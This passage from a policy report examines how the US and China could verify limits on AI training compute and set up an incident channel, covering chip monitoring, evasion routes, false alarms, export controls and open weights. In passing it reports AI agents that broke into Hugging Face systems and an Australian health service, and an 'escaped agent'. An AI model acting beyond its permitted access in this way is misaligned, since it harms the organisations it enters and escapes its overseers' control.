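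| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | No |

Checks on compliance with the ceiling of 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues therefore cannot rely on satellites, which helps to explain why they want to monitor such small groups of chips. A group of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach that ceiling, but 19 such groups could reach it in 100 days if they could work together efficiently.

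Cheating may not require a hidden site. Colossus 2, with the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, could in principle complete the 10²⁶ run in two days. If inspectors accounted for 99% of its work over a year, the missing 1% would be 5.4 million chip-days, enough for almost two forbidden runs. The same percentage error at Huawei's Horinger site would leave only a tenth of a run unexplained. Applying the same margin of error to both countries would therefore favour the one with the larger data centres, and Beijing would have good reason to demand more exact records from Washington than it offered in return.

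Even perfect records of large training runs would leave out four ways of making AI more capable.

A developer can improve an existing model, including an open-weight one, by training it further with far fewer operations than the original training needed. Scher and colleagues propose a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations for this later training.

When a small model is distilled from a large one, a limit on training that counts only the small model's own training ignores the work that went into the large one. Inspectors could look for AI-written text in the small model's training data, a method that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests for rules on synthetic data.

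A limit on training doesn't cover the extra computation a finished model can use on a problem at run time, which was a factor in the Hugging Face break-in. Barnett observes that if dangerous results take a lot of run-time computation, they may still require large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

**Work split between sites.** Ten sites with 2,900 chips each could share the 10²⁶ run. Each would draw about 3 megawatts, too little for satellite images to detect reliably. Sharing a run between distant sites is less efficient, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods. Barnett suggests possible responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for unusual data flows, though a skilled cheat might disguise them.

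Better algorithms also weaken the limit. Even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a model that needs 29,000 chips for 100 days today would need about 9,600 next year, just below the size that satellite images reliably reveal.

### The regime in *The Closing Window*

Barnett's monitoring regime combines most of these tools, and each part is meant to cover a gap left by another. States would ban training above a set amount of computation. They would move all but small clusters into monitored data centres, making it harder to split a run between sites. Devices on the hardware would distinguish forbidden training from permitted use, and trackers would follow new chips from the factory to those data centres. Legal restrictions on research would slow the development of better algorithms and distributed methods that would make the ban obsolete. Each state would enforce the rules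 at home and let its rivals check that it does.

People could keep using existing models, so they would give up less. If a state didn't trust the monitoring devices, its rival could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they were off, but it would lose everything the chips were doing. Barnett acknowledges that such a system would be of little use to governments that accept much less certainty, such as those relying on companies' own safety reports.

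The regime depends on nobody having already trained a catastrophically dangerous model. If someone has, the checkers must also monitor the use of trained models, and running one takes only a few chips. The owner could offer to delete the model, but ordinary training leaves many copies and saved versions on different machines, and an owner might extract the weights even from secure hardware with tamper-proof logs. Beijing can't tell whether the unreleased American models that Mills described in November are this dangerous. An agreement that covered only future training runs would not resolve that uncertainty.

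The two governments could make some progress before either accepted such a regime. Barnett recommends fitting new chips with location checks that can't be switched off, and selling small customers remote access to computing power instead of chips. Location checks work by timing a chip's signed replies to servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has stolen its secret key. Researchers from both countries have also begun to study verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that it could allow more cooperation on cross-border risks.

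### What an alarm means

Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that power records have a 50% chance of exposing a secret training run, an audit of chip use 40%, and staff interviews 30%. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%, so the chance that at least one catches it is 79%.

Assuming that the three checks are independent is optimistic. A state that moved the run to a secret site with a few loyal staff might defeat all three. In the worst case, the interviews and the audit would catch nothing that the power records had missed, and the combined chance of detection would be only 50%. Combining the chances also requires the checks to cover the same kind of cheating. If each covered a different route, a well-informed cheat would choose the route with a 30% chance of exposure, and the other two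 checks would not help.

False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose that a violation is under way in 5% of the periods under review, and that the three checks together raise a false alarm in 10% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented too. Out of 2,000 periods:

| | Periods | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 100 | 79 |
| No violation | 1,900 | 190 |
| Total | 2,000 | 269 |

Only 79 of the 269 alarms, about 29%, correspond to real violations. Honest periods are so much more common that even a modest rate of false alarms accounts for most of the total. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the chance of a violation from 5% to about 1.2%.

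The result also depends on what counts as an alarm. If each of the three checks had its own 10% false-alarm rate, at least one would go off in 27% of periods without a violation, and an alarm would mean a violation only 13% of the time. Adding checks catches more violations but also casts suspicion on more honest states, unless the rules require two checks to agree.

An alarm is therefore a better reason to ask for an explanation than to impose a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the suspect cluster and partial penalties. Suppose a follow-up inspection catches 80% of real violations and wrongly accuses 5% of honest states. Across the 269 alarms, it would correctly confirm about 63 violations and wrongly confirm about 10, so about 87% of confirmed alarms would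 be real violations.

Both governments would need to expect false alarms before they signed. If each faced a check every three months and both kept every promise, the chance of at least one false alarm within two years would be 81%.

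## Political obstacles and how they might be met

A well-designed channel can still fail if one government stops using it during a dispute about something else. In 2026 the United States and China quarrelled over chip exports and over whether Chinese companies had copied American models, and disputes over Taiwan have interrupted their contacts before. Their leaders still agreed to build an incident channel. Capability disclosure and limits on training face stronger resistance because they affect the American lead in AI. President Trump gives that lead as his reason for not working with China.

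### Chip controls and the timing of talks

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the September talks in New York excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to Stanciuc, these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Leaving them out made an incident channel easier to agree on, because the two sides didn't have to settle their hardest dispute first. But Washington remained free to change the controls at any time.

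The US tightened its chip export controls on 16 November, just as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for US licences to obtain the most advanced chips. Washington fears that chips sold there will end up in China. The rule also requires data centres anywhere in the world to obtain a licence before providing large amounts of advanced computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

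Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the U.S. chip export rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry vowed countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). The summit still went ahead, and Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The rule may still have done some damage, since neither government has announced a separate AI session between officials that month, but no public evidence connects this to the rule.

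The timing may owe as much to divisions in Washington as to strategy. The Treasury leads the AI talks, but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and it was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. The Commerce Department had loosened its policy in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that Bessent can promise anything about chip policy.

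Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. That would restrict Washington little if talks were rare. But if officials met four times a year and each quiet period lasted 30 days, Washington could not issue new restrictions for a third of the year, and Beijing could ask for extra meetings to delay a rule it disliked. Pressure before a summit can also produce results. In 2015 US officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions over commercial hacking, and within weeks Xi promised not to support the theft of trade secrets. A more modest rule would have each side tell the other privately, a few days ahead, that a restriction is coming and that the alert line will keep working.

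Washington and Beijing can keep chips off the agenda only if their aims stay modest. They could agree to notify each other of incidents without discussing who may buy chips. A cap on training compute, however, would limit how countries use their chips, and checking compliance would probably require a register of those chips. Beijing would have little reason to let inspectors count its chips while Washington restricted the supply.

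Belfield would use access to advanced chips as an inducement. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met an international agency's safeguards could import them. Beijing badly wants these chips. However, Belfield expected the agency to grow out of cooperation among US allies, so China might see it as a club with rules written by others. Washington would also have to allow the sale of chips that would help China catch up.

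As a side effect, licence applications under the November rule could reveal large Chinese training runs in foreign data centres to Washington before they start. This would amount to one-sided pre-notification, but it would also give Chinese companies a reason to train at home, where American officials can see less.

### Accusations of copying

A company can distil a rival's model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This became a diplomatic issue after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came surprisingly close to the best American models. Xiao recounts that people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models, and that Bessent floated sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

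Chinese organizations are suspicious of American AI too. China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao offers no technical evidence for or against either accusation.

The copying dispute is a weak argument against capability disclosure, because outsiders can distil a model only if they can query it, and Beijing could not do that merely by learning that an unreleased model existed. But the dispute gives American companies another reason to keep their best models in-house, which would make disclosure more useful and less likely. It also makes China's progress harder to judge. If much of Kimi K3's ability was copied from American models, Chinese laboratories may be further behind in original research than its performance suggests. Otherwise, the American lead is smaller than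 many in Washington had assumed.

The two governments should argue about distillation in their trade talks and keep it off the alert line. Elmgren and Koh's design covers theft by third parties, which both governments want to prevent. If it also covered copying by Chinese companies, officials in Beijing might treat every American question about an incident as the start of a sanctions case. This is another reason for the State Department to answer the line rather than the Treasury, which administers many US sanctions.

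### Taiwan

China has repeatedly cut off contacts with Washington over Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, Beijing cancelled three series of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change. One of the cancelled series was the talks on safety at sea, which Godek and Elmgren cite as a precedent for an AI dialogue. The two militaries did not resume these maritime talks until April 2024.

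A shared danger therefore does little to protect a channel. Climate change harms both countries and a collision at sea could start a war, but Beijing was willing to give up talks on both. The record on AI is slightly better. In July 2024 China halted arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, yet four months later Xi joined Biden in the statement on nuclear launch decisions. An alert desk would be harder to maintain, though, because it needs staff who answer every day, while the statement needed only a single agreement between the two leaders.

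The governments could state in the channel's terms that alerts and test messages will continue even if the wider dialogue stops. Beijing could ignore such a clause in a voluntary arrangement, so it also needs a reason to keep the line open. Suspending talks is an attractive punishment when Washington values them more than Beijing does. It would be less attractive if Chinese power companies had already received warnings that helped them clean their networks, so Washington could send such warnings while relations are calm.

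Scientists can keep some contact during a suspension. Xiao wants them to have safe venues, online or in third countries, and some assurance that taking part won't make future travel harder. They could keep comparing test methods, though they could not send an alert on a government's behalf.

### Opposition in Washington

The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that China wanted to "stop our progress" and that the United States should not join forces with it on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). Three days later he rejected working with Xi on governing AI, saying it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* adds that Trump has called fears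 about AI's threat to humanity a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson argued the same week that a moratorium or heavy regulation would lose "the race to China".

Bessent draws a different conclusion from the same lead. In May he told CNBC that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI because "we are in the lead", as *China Economy* (2026) reported.

Both men can support an incident channel. An alert about an escaped agent doesn't tell China how to build one, and Trump agreed to the channel in the same week that he ruled out opening up. A notice about an unreleased model is much closer to what he said a leader should not do. While he holds that view, the United States is very unlikely to disclose capabilities regularly, and people who want it to would do better to work on alerts and shared testing methods first.

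Bessent's reasoning could also undermine the talks later. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If Washington can negotiate only while it leads, a few more models like Kimi K3 would remove the justification for talks. Yet a smaller lead would make an exchange of notices fairer, because the two sides would have similar amounts to report.

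Supporters of talks have a stronger position than Trump's remarks suggest. After the September meeting, Bessent said moving from opacity to "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the safety regime these companies favour, with extensive testing, is easiest for a few rich companies to satisfy. This is a reason to examine their proposals in detail, but it doesn't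 make an alert line less useful.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans from 17–20 September, 73% of respondents said they were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. These answers show support for caution, but not necessarily for negotiating with Beijing. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps says that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that "aggressive action together" is very difficult because both have also declared AI valuable for global competition.

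The president can probably run an incident channel without new legislation, but the US government needs a law before it can promise to limit how companies use their own models. The bipartisan effort in the Senate had stalled by late September. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to resume it after the November midterm elections, in which his party then suffered losses.

Even without opposition, officials may neglect the channel in favour of easier subjects. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and could build trust. The Board of Trade that the leaders agreed on in May first met on 13 November, six months later. If the AI channel moved at the same pace, it would open in late March 2027. Farm sales may improve relations, but the alert desks would still need duty officers, so the governments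 need to set a separate date for opening them.

### What Chinese scholars and officials want

Chinese scholars broadly agree that talks should be narrow and between equals. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* makes clear that none of the scholars whose proposals appeared around the May summit spoke for the government.

Xiao makes the most specific proposal for where to start. She suggests that the two countries identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities involving AI. A joint technical working group would meet regularly to compare testing methods, expectations for pre-release tests, and incident reports. Because both governments still lack expertise, she thinks it is more practical to start with emergency contact points between agencies and develop them into a fuller crisis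 system later. Her plan is close to the IAPS plan, which is a good sign for the incident channel because the two plans come from different research communities.

Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, considers mutually acceptable "red lines" essential. He wants the two countries to expand the nuclear statement and to assess cross-border dangers such as loss of control over AI agents and misuse by terrorists. Both governments would have to commit to more under his approach than under Xiao's, because red lines would prohibit some actions, while a contact point would only pass messages.

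Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the harder each side in the competition seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become unless they share some guardrails. But she rules out frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US" and wants developing countries to take part in global governance.

The government's own position is more general. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi urged countries to establish early warning and emergency response systems for AI and to keep the technology under human control. In September Guo described the dialogue with Washington as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Shortly before the May summit, the official newspaper *People's Daily* called AI safety risks a challenge shared by both countries.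 An official who opposed the talks would be unlikely to say so publicly, so the published record probably understates disagreement in Beijing.

Xiao also criticises her own side, writing that Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda or specific aims for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed items. This is hard to reconcile with the objection to American standards. China could fix the problem by publishing a draft list of incidents that should trigger an alert, and Xiao's list would be a reasonable start.

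"Reciprocity" needs a definition as well. Bessent also said in his November speech that he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For unreleased models, reciprocity could mean that both countries report everything above the same threshold or disclose about the same amount. With a large American lead, a shared threshold would produce mostly American notices. An equal exchange might leave out the models that worry Beijing most.

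Shared tests would avoid part of this problem. Each government's experts could write half of them, and both countries would run the full set on their own models. Neither government would set the standard alone or hand over a model. The experts would still have to guard their questions, because a test reveals what its authors fear, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass.

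None of the three scholars asks governments to report what their companies' unreleased models can do. Xiao comes closest in calling for communication about frontier models' unexpected behaviour. The published Chinese views therefore support an incident channel and exchanges about testing, but give little reason to expect that Beijing would accept capability disclosure.

### Two states or many

Two governments can agree on a channel faster than 190 can, and most of the leading frontier AI companies are in the United States or China. Belfield estimated in 2024 that international governance of frontier AI could focus on five to ten very large companies. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to push the world towards an effective framework.

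A channel between the United States and China would exclude other countries that bear the risks. An OpenAI model entered an Australian health statistics service in June, and the Australian government would not have learned of it through such a channel. Some governments also suspect that safety rules will keep technology from them. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that measures taken "in the name of safety" must not become a way to deny countries technology.

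Several wider forums already exist. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts. Both deal only with non-military AI. The AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain, Japan and other countries have a network that does not include China. Britain and China hold bilateral government talks on AI. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 members include no major Western democracy.

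| Forum | What it could carry about unreleased models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | Alerts about incidents that involve them. Capability disclosures only if both governments agree to add them. | Leaves out other countries at risk |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | General findings, such as how long companies keep models in-house or how often such models cause incidents | Too many participants for secrets, and no military AI |
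| Network of AI safety institutes | Testing methods, and results that companies let the institutes share | China is outside |
| UK-China talks | Methods, and incidents in Britain's own tests | Britain would need permission to share American companies' results |
| China's new organisation | Chinese disclosures and warnings to developing countries | No access to American models |

The British route looks promising because Britain's institute tests some American models before release. But in September the US government asked companies not to give the institute pre-release access, and it might do so again if it suspected that test results were reaching China. Britain could more safely tell China about an accident in its own laboratory, such as the unsanctioned actions its institute reported in August.

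Belfield hoped that the network of institutes would gradually become an International AI Agency. Members would carry out joint evaluations, agree on safeguards, monitor compliance and then try out inspections of data centres. Such an agency could eventually receive confidential reports on unreleased models, as nuclear inspectors receive reports on reactors. But the prospect is remote. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

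The question of which countries take part is a smaller obstacle to an incident channel than to general rules. Guo prefers the UN as the main channel but has also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", so Beijing evidently sees no need to choose between them. The two governments could answer much of the objection from other countries by promising to send the same alert to any third country that an incident affects. That country's defenders would need the warning as urgently as anyone, and sharing it would add little risk because a first notice need not describe the model.

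### Models that anyone can download

Governments cannot recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. They can order websites to remove the files, but people who have already downloaded them can keep running, copying and retraining the model. If two governments promised to keep a dangerous capability from criminals, letting even one company publish the weights of a model with that capability would permanently break the promise.

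American restraint can limit access to a dangerous capability only until a Chinese company matches and releases it. If Amodei's estimate that American companies rarely lead by more than 6 to 12 months holds for hacking, a Chinese company could match Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between October 2026 and April 2027. If that company then published the weights, the selected defenders who alone received Mythos's most dangerous version from Anthropic would have had less than a year to patch their systems. Washington cannot extend that period without China's help.

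Beijing has reasons to refuse. Chinese companies compete abroad mainly through open models, which also support China's claim to be sharing AI with developing countries. Open models are useful for defence as well. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff first tried to fight off OpenAI's agents with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they switched to an open Chinese model. A blanket ban on open release would have removed that option.

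A narrower promise could apply before release, while the developer can still change its plans. Each government could require tests for a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and give the other 30 days' notice before a company publishes the weights of a model that comes close to the limit. Notice matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw or put under tighter safeguards if something goes wrong. After an open release, the people at risk must rely mostly on their own preparations.

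China and the United States could also exchange notifications. China would notify the United States before Chinese companies published powerful open models, and the United States would notify China when American companies began using equally powerful models internally. Each would reveal the part of its industry that most worries the other. Neither government has publicly proposed this, and Trump's present position rules out the American notifications. Other countries would also need to join eventually, because a company in a third country could publish a model that both governments had agreed to hold back.
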